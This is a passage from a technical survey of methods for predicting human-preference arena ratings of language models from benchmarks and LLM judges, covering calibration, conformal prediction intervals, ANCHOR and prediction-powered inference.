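The random split gives much higher figures. Gutierrez and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of models in training. Another likely reason is that the leaderboard contains many variants of the same few base models, so a random split puts models closely related to the test models into the training set. The verbosity results support this explanation. Exam questions are a poor measure of how wordy a model is, and the weights failed completely on the largest models, yet rho was 0.70 on the random tenth. The weights may have favored questions that identify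 a model's family, which would make it possible to predict that family's usual wordiness.

Holding out whole model families would test this directly. The developer would fit the weights without any model built on Qwen, for example, then predict only the Qwen models' ratings, and repeat this for each family. Fine-tuned models have to be grouped with their base model, even if their names differ. If the weights don't predict better than a plain average in this test, the plain average is the safer choice for a model with a new design.

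Gutierrez and colleagues fitted weights to 64 models from one of five families and tested them on large Llama or Qwen models. The best training family was the same as the tested one in 11 of 24 cases, which they describe as close to a random choice. A random pick among five would match about five times, so there may be some advantage to training on the same family. However, Qwen was also the best training family for four of the 12 Llama tests, and the 24 cases share many models. Weights can also carry over to the next generation of a known family. In another test, weights fitted to older Llama and Qwen models reached a rho of 0.81 on newer ones for ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking, compared with 0.60 unweighted.

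Good results required fitting the weights on about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 models were sometimes enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues found those 20 by trying many groups and keeping the one that did best on the test models. They could not find a rule for choosing such a group in advance. A developer who has arena ratings for a few dozen models is therefore much less likely to get good predictions than these results suggest.

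### Combining incomplete results

Developers often have to compare models that took different tests. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, handle this by treating each question as a voter that ranks the models that answered it. They combine the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two competitors. Each model has a strength $\gamma$, and its chance of coming first is its share of the total strength. The same rule then applies to the remaining models. If models A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the chance that they finish in that order is $\frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{3}$, or one in three.

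This lets a developer pool right-or-wrong results, numerical marks and arena votes, because only the models' order on each question counts. The rankings stayed largely the same with up to 95 percent of the results missing. But Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues checked the rankings against average scores on existing leaderboards, not against human preference. Kendall's tau in those checks ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. The method also doesn't determine which questions matter to arena voters. Every question gets an equal vote, so a pool of mostly exam questions will still rank models by exam performance.

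### What an answer key leaves out

An answer key can be used to check whether the final answer was right, but not whether the explanation was clear, the tone suited the request or the model sensibly asked what the user meant. Many arena prompts also have no single right answer. In Gan and colleagues' voice study, a system built on GPT-4o mini scored well below Qwen3-Omni on the tests (0.50 vs. 0.58), but users rated it higher (4.5 vs. 4.2 out of 6). Users complained mostly about robotic speech, stilted conversation and wordiness, and far less often about the assistant misunderstanding what they said.

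Training after the base model is complete greatly affects these qualities. Ni and colleagues found that base models' MixEval scores correlated 0.95 with those of their chat versions, and suggested that abilities from the first stage of training may matter more to voters than later refinement. But Huang and colleagues' ten assistants shared one base model, and their ratings without style control were spread over 365 Elo points, about as much as the 34 models in MixEval's table. A test of the base model could not have predicted any of that spread, though some of it is noise from a small number of votes, and professional developers would probably produce fewer very poor assistants.

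Tests with answer keys are better suited to early decisions because they are cheap and can compare base models that can't yet hold a conversation. MixEval takes about 6 percent of the time and cost of running MMLU. Ni and colleagues estimate that rating one model on Chatbot Arena costs about $2,900, assuming five cents a vote. MixEval still uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify the chosen option in each response or compare the response with the reference answer. This is much easier than judging quality, and it leaves little room for bias toward a particular style or toward models from GPT-3.5 Turbo's own family.

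These tests are also a useful check on a judged benchmark. If a new checkpoint gains on Arena-Hard while its science and reasoning scores fall, the developer should see whether its answers have simply become longer.

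## Estimating an arena rating for an unreleased model

Most benchmarks report an average score or a win rate against an anchor model, and neither can be read as an arena rating. Three methods published in 2026 estimate that rating before anyone has voted on the new model. Estimates from the most thoroughly tested method differed from the human rating by 18 Elo points on average, about the same error as a rating based on 240 human votes. All three methods use human votes on older models to put their estimates on the same scale as human ratings. With no votes on the new model itself, a judge's bias for or against that model will distort the estimate.

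### From judged battles to a rating

A developer can convert a win rate against one anchor model into a rating by adding the rating difference that the win rate implies to the anchor's own rating. For example, winning 60 percent of battles against a model rated 1,400 gives a rating of about 1,470. Any flaw in the anchor carries over to the estimate, so all three methods use many opponents instead.

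Public releases of arena data make this practical, because they contain users' prompts, the old models' answers and the votes. The new model answers the same prompts, and a judge compares its answers with the stored ones. In the simplest version, the software keeps the old models' human ratings $R_j$ fixed and looks for the one rating $R$ that makes the judge's verdicts most probable. If the new model has $n_j$ battles against model $j$ and wins $W$ battles in all, that rating satisfies

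$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{1 + 10^{-(R - R_j)/400}} = W$$

The left side is the expected number of wins under the rating formula. Suppose the new model has 100 battles against each of three models rated 1,300, 1,400 and 1,500, and wins 70, 57 and 43 of them, for a total of 170. The formula gives an expected total of 170 wins for a model rated about 1,449, so that is the estimate.

The estimate is on the scale of the old ratings, and researchers who fit ratings to public data choose their own zero point. To compare the estimate with today's leaderboard, the developer can subtract the old rating of a model that is still listed and add that model's current rating. The studies below fit ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings without style control, so their accuracy figures don't directly apply to Arena's default Text ratings.

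### JudgeArena's mixed ratings

JudgeArena, the evaluation software from Lushtaku and colleagues, fits one Bradley-Terry model to a mixture of battles. People decided the battles between old models, and a judge decides those involving the new one. The software converts the judge's two scores, each from 0 to 10, into a win probability:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A score of 10 against 1 counts as 0.94 of a win, and 10 against 9 as 0.57. These fractions replace the whole wins in $W$.

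Lushtaku and colleagues tested the idea by having Gemma 4 31B judge 2,000 battles among 20 models. The resulting ratings differed from those from human votes by 54 Elo points on average. Counting each verdict as a full win or loss gave a clearly larger error. The judge replaced the voters for all 20 models in this test. In normal use it replaces them only for the new model, so the error could be higher or lower.

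Some of the 54 points may be sampling error in the votes. Each model had only about 200 battles, which gives its rating a standard error of about 25 points.

Lushtaku and colleagues then estimated ratings for eight small open models, using 1,000 judged battles for each. Olmo-3-7B-Think's estimated rating was 886, with a 95 percent interval from 845 to 912. They computed the interval by resampling, so it doesn't account for systematic differences between the judge and voters. The interval is probably too narrow, since it extends only 41 points below the estimate and 26 above, while the average error in the earlier test was 54 points.

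### Why judges exaggerate the distances

Kargi and Salinas measured this kind of error for eight judges and 55 models. When they counted verdicts as wins, losses and ties, most judges ordered the models well, but the average rating error ranged from 27.5 to 63.4 points. On average, the judges rated the weakest quarter of models 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. Every judge showed this tendency, with correlations between error and human rating from 0.49 to 0.90.

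Random mistakes by the judge can't explain this, because they would shrink the distances. Kargi and Salinas also examined biases related to position, length and the judge's own model family, and concluded that they don't explain the steady rise from weak models to strong ones.

They attribute the pattern to information lost when scores are converted to wins. A judge that scores two answers 9 and 8 has a much weaker preference than one that scores them 8 and 2, but each verdict counts as one full win. Battles between two models from the strongest quarter had a median score gap of 0.61 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 1.54 for battles between the strongest and weakest quarters. If a judge slightly prefers the stronger model on prompt after prompt, counting each preference as a full win makes that model look dominant, even though many voters would have chosen its opponent.

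One of their experiments suggests that the size of the gap matters less than this explanation implies. When they ignored the gap and counted every judged win as 0.75 and every loss as 0.25, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 when they used the gaps. The fixed values did better for five of the eight judges. Both results make sense if a full win overstates how likely a voter is to agree with the judge. When these judges and the voters both picked a winner, they agreed in 72 to 78 percent of battles, so 0.75 is close to the chance that a voter would agree.

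In the earlier example of a judge that always picks the majority's favourite, A won 70 percent of the battles according to the judge but only 60 percent of the human votes. The judge therefore inflates A's lead from 70 Elo points to 147.

Counting each win as a constant fraction is useful for a developer whose judge only picks a winner. Kargi and Salinas chose 0.75 after seeing the results, and other constants did worse. The average error was 27.0 points at 0.65 and 35.4 at 0.95. A developer would have to test different constants on models that already have human ratings to choose one.

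### Calibrated win probabilities

Kargi and Salinas's main method does use the gap. The judge marks both answers on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, from 1 to 10. It does this in both presentation orders, and the average difference between the two answers' marks is the gap $s$. The battle then counts as

$$\tilde y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

of a win. This is JudgeArena's formula, except that $\beta$ comes from data. The software chooses the $\beta$ that makes the human votes most probable, using only battles in which the voter picked a winner and leaving out every battle that involves the new model.

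For the eight judges, $\beta$ ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. At $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 0.6 counts as 0.57 of a win, a gap of 1.5 as 0.68 and a gap of 4 as 0.88. Voters roughly matched this curve, agreeing with the judges in 53 percent of battles with the smallest gaps and in 85 percent of those with gaps above 4.

Here, unlike in JudgeArena, the old models' ratings also come from the judge's calibrated probabilities. Human votes on old models affect the ratings only through $\beta$. The software first fits the old models' ratings, then holds them fixed while it fits the new model's rating.

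Kargi and Salinas treated each of the 55 models in turn as new. Calibration reduced the average error from 45.9 points with ordinary labels to 17.9, and the error fell for every judge. The order of the models hardly changed, with Spearman's rho moving by at most 0.012 for any judge. Calibration therefore helps developers estimate the gap between two models, but not determine which is ahead.

The method also slightly overcorrects, rating the strongest quarter of models 24 points too low on average and the weakest quarter 12 points too high. It is therefore likely to underrate a candidate for first place somewhat.

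The human ratings in this test are uncertain, since each is based on roughly 900 battles. To see whether the improvement depended on luck in the votes, Kargi and Salinas refitted the human ratings on 200 resampled sets of votes. The calibrated method had the lower average error every time, by about 27 points.

In this test, the judge and the voters saw the same answers to the same prompts, so an unusually good set of answers raised both ratings. An unreleased model will later answer different prompts on the arena, which adds error that the test leaves out.

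The method needs fairly little data. The median judge's error was 86 points with five judged battles for each model in the pool, and 19 points with 200 battles. Fitting $\beta$ to votes on five old models worked almost as well as using votes on 44, with errors for three judges of 19.2 points using five models and 17.8 using 44. The fit for the old models' ratings still used the full pool.

The value of $\beta$ depends on the marking scale, so a developer who changes the instructions must refit it. For three judges, $\beta$ was between 4.4 and 4.9 when marks ran from 0 to 1, and between 0.04 and 0.05 when they ran from 0 to 100. With $\beta$ refitted for each scale, changing the scale changed a judge's average error by at most about 3 points.

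Calibration fails when the gap only weakly predicts what voters prefer. On French battles from ComparIA, the fitted $\beta$ for two Qwen judges fell to 0.13 and 0.14, which pushed almost every battle towards a tie. Their average errors still fell, in one case from 82.9 to 47.8 points, because moving the ratings closer together removes large errors. But the ranking got much worse, with rho falling from 0.85 to 0.66 for one judge and from 0.81 to 0.58 for the other. Before using this method, a developer should check on old votes that agreement rises with the gap, and look at rank correlation as well as average error.

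### Prediction intervals from past errors

An estimated rating of 1,480 is hard to use without knowing how far off it might be. Resampling the judged battles shows only how much the estimate depends on which battles were included. It doesn't reveal the judge's bias, because a judge that overrates a model does so in every resample. Kargi and Salinas therefore use conformal prediction, which bases the intervals on the method's errors for models with known human ratings.

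For each old model $i$, the software estimates the rating as if the model were new and computes a normalised error:

$$S_i = \frac{|\hat R_i - R_i|}{\text{SE}_i}$$

Here $\hat R_i$ is the estimate, $R_i$ the human rating and $\text{SE}_i$ the standard error from resampling that model's battles. The software sorts these values from smallest to largest. With $n$ old models and a target coverage of 90 percent, it takes the value in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, and calls it $\hat q$. The new model's interval is

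$$\hat R \pm \hat q \cdot \text{SE}$$

With 54 old models, $0.9 \times 55$ is 49.5, so $\hat q$ is the 50th smallest normalised error. If that value is 4 and the new model's standard error is 9 points, the interval extends 36 points above and below the predicted rating.

If the new model is drawn from the same population as the old ones, its normalised error is equally likely to have any rank among the 55, so the chance that it is one of the 50 smallest is $50/55$, or 91 percent. This requires no assumption about the shape of the errors or the quality of the judge. A poor judge produces large past errors, which widen the intervals.

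To test the intervals, Kargi and Salinas split the 55 models at random into 27 for measuring errors and 28 for testing, and repeated this five times. The widths in the table are in Elo points, measured from the bottom of the interval to the top.

| Judge | Error, win/loss labels | Error, calibrated | Interval width, win/loss labels | Interval width, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 | 17.1 | 261 | 78 |
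| Gemma 4 26B | 55.9 | 15.7 | 220 | 78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.2 | 21.0 | 235 | 143 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.4 | 14.4 | 244 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0 | 13.6 | 212 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.9 | 24.5 | 249 | 133 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.5 | 19.8 | 187 | 103 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 132 | 78 |

The intervals contained the human rating about as often as intended, in 89 to 98 percent of cases with win/loss labels and 92 to 96 percent with calibrated labels. The intervals were 39 to 70 percent narrower with calibrated labels. Even the narrowest extend about 37 points on either side of the estimate, which is precise enough to roughly place a model on the leaderboard but not to rank it against models with similar ratings.

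A judge's error with win/loss labels poorly predicts its error after calibration. DeepSeek-V3.2 had by far the largest error before calibration but a typical one afterwards, because most of its error came from a consistent stretching of the scale, which $\beta$ could remove.

### When the new model is unlike the old ones

The 90 percent coverage is an average across models, so coverage can be lower within one group. Among 55 models, it allows about five misses. If all five were among the 14 strongest models, coverage for that quarter would be only 64 percent. Different judges' errors also varied most in that quarter.

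The guarantee also assumes that the new model's error follows the same distribution as the old models' errors. To test what happens when this assumption weakens, Kargi and Salinas took $\hat q$ from their main set of votes and applied it to a newer set with more recent models. Coverage was 71 percent instead of the intended 90 percent. Recomputing $\hat q$ from models in the newer set raised coverage to 94 percent. Keeping the old $\beta$ raised the average error only from 23.0 to 23.9 points. A developer can therefore keep $\beta$ for a while but should recompute $\hat q$ whenever new models receive human ratings.

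Another test imitated the real situation by using only models that had appeared before a cutoff date to predict those that appeared later. The calibrated intervals covered 93 percent of the later models across three cutoffs in May 2025 and five judges. The intervals were typically 129 points wide, and the average error was 25 points. With win/loss labels, coverage was only 78 percent. The 93 percent coverage is encouraging, but the cutoffs span just three weeks, so the later models probably came from much the same generation as the earlier ones.

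A new frontier model can violate the assumption in several ways. It may be stronger than every model with a known error, in a range where the calibrated method already tends to underrate models. Its training may produce answers unlike any in the old data, which the judge may rate higher or lower than voters do. It may also attract harder prompts once it is public. The interval doesn't account for any of these possibilities, because the standard error measures only how much the verdicts vary from battle to battle.

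### ANCHOR's separate sensitivity and bias

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, model the judge's departures from human preference in more detail. Their method, ANCHOR, allows each judge to stretch or shrink distances by its own amount and to favour certain kinds of answer. For judge $k$, the chance that the new model beats model $j$ is

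$$P = \text{logistic}\big(c_k(\xi_{\text{new}} - \xi_j) + b_k(x_{\text{new}}) - b_k(x_j)\big)$$

The $\xi$ terms are strengths on the human scale. The sensitivity $c_k$ is above 1 for a judge that exaggerates differences and below 1 for one that understates them. The features $x$ describe an answer and its prompt, for example length or formatting, and $b_k$ is how much the judge rewards those features beyond what the models' human ratings explain.

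The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit the old models' strengths to human votes alone.
2. Keep those strengths fixed and fit each judge's sensitivity and bias to its verdicts on old models.
3. Keep everything from the first two steps fixed and fit the new model's strength to the verdicts on its battles.

Suppose a judge prefers the new model to an old one in 80 percent of battles, which is 1.39 on the logistic scale, or 241 Elo points. If the judge's bias toward long answers accounts for 0.4 of the 1.39 and the judge's sensitivity is 2, the estimated human difference is $(1.39 - 0.4)/2$, or 0.49, which is 86 Elo points.

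Mistakes in the first two steps carry over into the third, so ANCHOR adds a correction. It compares each actual verdict with the probability the model predicted and combines the differences, using weights that cancel the main effect of the earlier mistakes. The software computes each part of the correction on battles it did not use for the fit. It also uses the differences between verdicts and predictions to estimate a confidence interval.

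Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, with ten judges and 23,284 human votes. They treated each model in turn as new, using seven of the judges each time. They represented each answer with 12 numbers derived from a text embedding. For comparison, they pooled the human and judged battles in one ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, much as JudgeArena does but without its fractional wins. They reported errors on the logistic scale, which are converted here to Elo points.

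| | ANCHOR | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square rating error | 32 | 50 |
| Average width of 95% interval | 64 | 128 |
| Intervals containing the human rating | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

ANCHOR also placed models more accurately than any other method tested, with an average error of 0.55 places, compared with 0.85 for the next best. However, its 95 percent intervals are too narrow. They should have contained about 19 of the 20 human ratings, but contained fewer. Part of the shortfall arises because the intervals ignore uncertainty in the human ratings themselves. Another likely cause is that real judges don't follow the formula exactly, since coverage stayed close to 95 percent in simulations where judges did.

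The error of 32 points is not comparable to Kargi and Salinas's 17.9. A root-mean-square error weights large misses more heavily than a plain average does, and the studies used different models, judges and numbers of votes.

ANCHOR depends on two main assumptions. Each judge must treat the new model's answers as it treated similar answers from old models, and the old data must contain such answers. A judge that favours its own family will distort the method's estimates unless the measured features reveal the family. Unmeasured features can also cause errors. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a preference for length that ANCHOR could not observe, it placed new models incorrectly, even though the estimated scores remained in nearly the right order.

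Correcting for a measured feature can also do harm. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length helped only when the human raters did not share the judge's length preference. On SummEval's article summaries, people also preferred longer texts, and the correction lowered the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 0.52 to 0.43. ANCHOR could have a similar problem, because its formula for human votes contains no answer features. If voters and judges both like long answers, the fit may treat part of that shared preference as judge bias and deduct points that voters would have given. Arena's style control removes most of the voters' preference from the target, so this risk is greatest when predicting ratings without style control.

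### What more judging cannot fix

Running more judged battles is inexpensive, but Zhou and colleagues show why it can make up for scarce human votes only up to a point. If all the strengths in ANCHOR's formula were doubled and every judge's sensitivity were halved, the product $c_k(\xi_{\text{new}} - \xi_j)$ would stay the same, and so would the predicted probabilities for every judged battle. The judges' verdicts can therefore show that the new model's lead over X is twice X's lead over Y, but only human votes can determine whether those leads are 20 and 10 points or 40 and 20.

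With $n_H$ human votes on old models and $N_J$ judged battles, the variance of the estimated rating behaves like

$$\frac{a}{n_H} + \frac{d}{N_J}$$

where $a$ and $d$ depend on the models and judges. Increasing $N_J$ shrinks only the second term. In a simulation with 1,000 human votes, Zhou and colleagues raised the number of judged battles from 1,000 to 16,000. The judges' contribution to the variance fell sharply, while the votes' contribution hardly changed.

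The exception is a comparison between two equally strong models. Doubling a difference of zero leaves it at zero, so more judging keeps improving the estimate of whether the new model matches a particular old one. A developer checking whether a candidate has caught up with a competitor can therefore gain more from extra judging than one measuring a large lead. This holds only if ANCHOR's formula is right, because extra judging doesn't remove a bias that the formula omits.

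It is difficult to rank a new model exactly, even under ideal conditions. In simulations that followed the formula, with 500 judged battles for the new model, ANCHOR placed it between the correct two neighbours 41 percent of the time when the old models were about 17 Elo points apart, and 85 percent of the time when they were about 69 points apart.

### Adding human votes on the new model

None of the three methods needs votes on the new model, but a developer may be able to collect some from paid raters or from an anonymous test on an arena. A rating based only on human votes against opponents of similar strength has a standard error of about 25 Elo points after 200 votes and 11 after 1,000. About 240 votes give an average error of 18 points, the same as Kargi and Salinas's calibrated estimate. A rating from a few dozen votes would be much less accurate than the judge's, while one from the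 1,000 votes that Arena requires for a listing would be more accurate.

Votes and verdicts can also work together. In prediction-powered inference, the judge decides many battles and people vote on a few. The estimate is the judge's win rate, corrected by the average difference between the votes and the judge's verdicts on the battles that have both:

$$\hat p = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde y_i}_{\text{judge only}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \tilde y_j)}_{\text{votes minus judge}}$$

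Suppose the judge gives the new model 62 percent of 5,000 battles. On another 400 battles, the judge gives it 61 percent and the voters give it 55 percent, a difference of 6 points. The corrected win rate is $62 - 6 = 56$ percent, which reduces the model's lead over the field from 85 Elo points to 42. This removes the judge's bias toward this model without assuming that the bias is the same for other models.

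The price is that the judge contributes little precision. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the gain depends on the correlation $r$ between votes and verdicts. With the best weighting of the two sources and unlimited judged battles, each human vote is worth

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

votes. When a judge and voters both pick winners about half the time for each side, $r$ is close to Cohen's kappa. For Kargi and Salinas's judges, kappa was between 0.44 and 0.55 on battles without ties, so 1,000 votes would do the work of about 1,240 to 1,430.

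The weight given to the judge affects the standard error of the estimate. In the example, with a correlation of 0.5, the estimate from the 400 votes alone has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The formula above, which gives the judge full weight, has a standard error of 2.6, slightly worse than ignoring the judge. The best weighting reduces it to 2.2.

Dorner and colleagues also proved a general limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that removes all of the judge's bias can make each human label worth more than two labels used without the judge. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when one of the best models judged much weaker ones. The meaning of "no more accurate" is less clear in an arena, where a model's score is a win rate, but the correlation formula still applies and gives gains well below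 two for current judges.

ANCHOR's results are consistent with this limit because Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to methods that don't assume the judges' errors on old models carry over to the new one, and ANCHOR does. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, this assumption allowed ANCHOR to reach a rating error of about 17 Elo points with 500 judged battles, compared with 31 for 150 human votes on the new model.

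*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri et al., 2024) uses the same correction to give each model a range of possible ranks. The user chooses a probability, such as 95 percent, that every model's true rank falls within its range, and this holds given enough votes. The paper tests the method on 6,336 battles among 12 Chatbot Arena models, comparing rankings based on human votes for all the battles, GPT-4 verdicts for all of them, and GPT-4 verdicts plus human votes for 990. With GPT-4 alone, 7 of the 12 models, including the top two, had a different most likely rank than they did with all the human votes. Adding the 990 human votes reduced that number to 3.

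GPT-4 alone also gave narrower ranges than the combination, which made its rankings look more certain even though they were wrong more often. The choice of judge still mattered after the correction, since adding judgments from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to the human votes improved the rankings, but adding GPT-3.5's did not.

This method needs some human votes for every model. In the main test, each model appeared in 165 of the 990 battles judged by people. The benefit of additional votes rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The guarantee also assumes that the votes come from the same population as the target ranking. If paid raters had different tastes from arena users, their votes would correct the judge towards the wrong ranking.

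A developer can rank models with fewer votes by choosing which pairs of models and which prompts people vote on. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses the pairs with a sorting algorithm and the prompts with a language model, which predicts where voters will clearly prefer one answer. The method corrects for the prompts not being a random sample, and it stops voting on each pair as soon as the evidence is strong enough. On several datasets, it produced accurate rankings with about 7 to 22 percent of the full evaluation budget.

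The stopping rule works like a series of bets. A score measuring the evidence that the new model is better starts at 1. With a moderate bet and randomly chosen prompts, each vote for the new model multiplies the score by 1.2, and each vote against it multiplies the score by 0.8. Voting ends when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of naming the wrong winner below 5 percent. If voters prefer the new model 60 percent of the time, reaching 20 takes about 150 votes. For a 15-point rating lead, it takes about 3,200 votes, even with a bet suited to that difference, so careful choice of prompts is most valuable when the models are close. The rule identifies the better model but doesn't measure its lead, so a developer who needs a rating still has to estimate the win rate.

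## How well predictions hold for similar and new models

Nearly all the agreement figures so far are for models that people had already ranked, many of them far apart in strength. Developers usually need to predict the rank of a model that has no votes yet and is close in strength to its rivals. Benchmarks are much less reliable at ordering similar models than models that vary widely in strength, and they are somewhat less reliable for newer models.

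### Retrospective tests and recorded forecasts

The correlations for MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench and MixEval are all retrospective, meaning that they compare a benchmark with existing votes. The 17.9-point error that Kargi and Salinas measured by treating each of 55 ranked models in turn as new is also retrospective. A prospective test would require recording the prediction before the votes are cast.

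Some retrospective figures also come from very few models. *DR-Arena* (2026), which tests research agents on tasks generated from the live web, reports a Spearman's rho of 0.94 with the human ratings on Search Arena. It covers only six models, so a rho of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. A second such swap would lower rho to 0.89.

Even when one model's votes are left out of the calculation, the results can still influence the test. Researchers may try several judges or scoring rules and keep the one that matches the known ranking. A judge such as Gemma 4 is newer than the votes in Kargi and Salinas's test, so its training data could include some of those battles. The separate trials also share most of their data. Zhou and colleagues point this out about their 20 trials, and add that their reference ratings use some of the same votes as their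 method.

Kargi and Salinas's test with cutoff dates in May 2025 came closer to a forecast. Its average error was 25 points, compared with about 22 for their ordinary test on the same collection of votes, so leaving out later data reduced accuracy only slightly. But they ran this test after all the votes had been collected. Frick and colleagues computed their measures before collecting votes on nine newly trained models, but they used those votes to find out which measure had worked best.

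None of these studies published a predicted arena rating and then scored it against later votes. Such a test could use the estimated ratings that Lushtaku and colleagues published in August 2026 for eight small open models, which they did not compare with human ratings. The estimates range from 357 for EuroLLM-1.7B to 1,103 for Qwen3.5-9B. Most methods would get the order roughly right with gaps that wide, so it would be more useful to test how close the estimated ratings are to the human ones.

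*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) covers forecasts of benchmark accuracy, a target related to arena rankings. It releases 1,514 estimates by a language model of how often a named system will answer benchmark questions correctly. The language model ranked systems less accurately if they were released after its training cutoff. A simple regression on features of the systems' names lost about as much accuracy on these newer systems, which suggests that they are harder to rank even for a method that doesn't rely on having read about them.

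A useful record of arena rating forecasts would name the leaderboard and date, give an interval for each rating, and include every model the forecaster tried. Even 20 forecasts would be informative. Kargi and Salinas got 71 percent coverage from outdated error margins, which corresponds to about 14 of 20 ratings falling within their intervals. If the intervals had 90 percent coverage, 14 or fewer would fall within them only about 1 percent of the time.

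### Pairs of similar models

Gao and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, measured agreement on close pairs with a version of Kendall's tau. They counted only pairs whose Arena ratings differ by at most $u$ points and whose 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap:

$$\tau_u = \frac{S - O}{\sqrt{(S + O)(S + O + T)}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of these pairs that the benchmark and Arena order the same way, $O$ is the number they order oppositely, and $T$ is the number that the benchmark leaves tied. Arena has no ties among these pairs because the two models' intervals in each pair do not overlap. If the benchmark orders nine pairs the same way as Arena and three oppositely, with no ties, $\tau_u$ is $(9-3)/12 = 0.5$.

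Gao and colleagues then lowered $u$ until only the closest 5 percent of pairs remained. Agreement fell sharply for almost every combination of prompts and judge. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as judge, tau fell by 0.25 for pairs within about 40 Elo points, roughly the gap between Qwen 1.5 72B and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. If there were no ties, one more pair in every eight was in the wrong order. These errors matter because voters had clearly separated the models in every pair counted.

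The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, so the closest 5 percent is at most eight pairs, and reversing one of eight changes tau by 0.25. The results from different judges also aren't independent confirmation, because they all use the same models.

### Results on recent models

Kargi and Salinas repeated their main test on a newer set of Arena votes and on French votes from ComparIA. The table compares results for the seven judges they ran on the newer Arena votes, all with calibrated win probabilities.

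| Judge | Rho, older Arena votes | Rho, newer Arena votes | Rho, ComparIA | Error, older | Error, newer | Error, ComparIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.965 | 0.945 | 0.785 | 15.7 | 19.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.946 | 0.930 | not run | 17.1 | 17.4 | not run |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.970 | 0.923 | 0.660 | 13.6 | 20.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.938 | 0.921 | 0.746 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
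| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.965 | 0.908 | 0.748 | 19.8 | 22.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.966 | 0.901 | 0.769 | 14.4 | 24.0 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.872 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 24.5 | 31.1 | 35.3 |

Every judge ranked the newer Arena models less accurately than the older ones, and the average rho fell from 0.95 to 0.90. The newer set contains mostly strong models, which are harder to separate. Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest of the seven judges, lost the most accuracy, so a developer who keeps one judge for years should recheck it against recent votes.

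Lushtaku and colleagues found lower correlations on the same newer Arena data. For seven judges with their tuned instructions, rho ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 on the 20 models with the most battles. The highest value, for DeepSeek-V3.2, had an interval from 0.47 to 0.92. They attribute the low values to the models being stronger and closer together. That is plausible, but sampling error probably contributed too, since DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.93 in Kargi and Salinas's test, which had about 50 models and roughly 12 times as many battles. If the 20 models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 40 points, a standard error of 25 points in each judged rating would by itself limit the correlation to about 0.85.

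*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, reports the lowest agreement, a tau of 0.33 to 0.51 between all-pairs rankings and Arena's. Its judges ordered 67 to 76 percent of model pairs the same way as Arena. If scores are normally distributed, this tau corresponds to a rho of about 0.48 to 0.71.

### Why a narrow field lowers the correlation

A benchmark's correlation can fall even if its errors stay the same size. Suppose that each predicted rating equals the human rating plus an unrelated error, and that both are normally distributed. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of $s$ and the errors one of $e$, then

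$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}, \qquad \text{share of pairs in the right order} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{s}{e}$$

An average error of 17.9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22. In the next table, the errors stay that size and only the gap between the models changes.

| Standard deviation of the models' ratings | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 0.96 | 91% |
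| 40 points | 0.88 | 84% |
| 20 points | 0.67 | 73% |
| 5 points | 0.22 | 57% |

The last row resembles the top of Arena's Text leaderboard. In the table that IT之家 published for the first week of September 2026, the top ten models scored between 1,492 and 1,507 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. A method that correlates 0.96 with human ratings across a wide range of models would order pairs from that top ten only slightly better than chance.

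Gao and colleagues describe the benchmarks' performance as degrading on similar models, but by the same arithmetic, agreement on close pairs would fall even if the judge were equally accurate on every pair. Although the drop matters to anyone choosing between similar models, it doesn't show that the judge has special difficulty with them.

### Other causes of disagreement

A narrow range of model strength probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. By the formula above, a tau of 0.5 means the errors are as large as the spread among the models. Their models ranged from Qwen2.5 72B to o3, so the spread was probably well above 22 points, and the errors were probably larger than in Kargi and Salinas's test.

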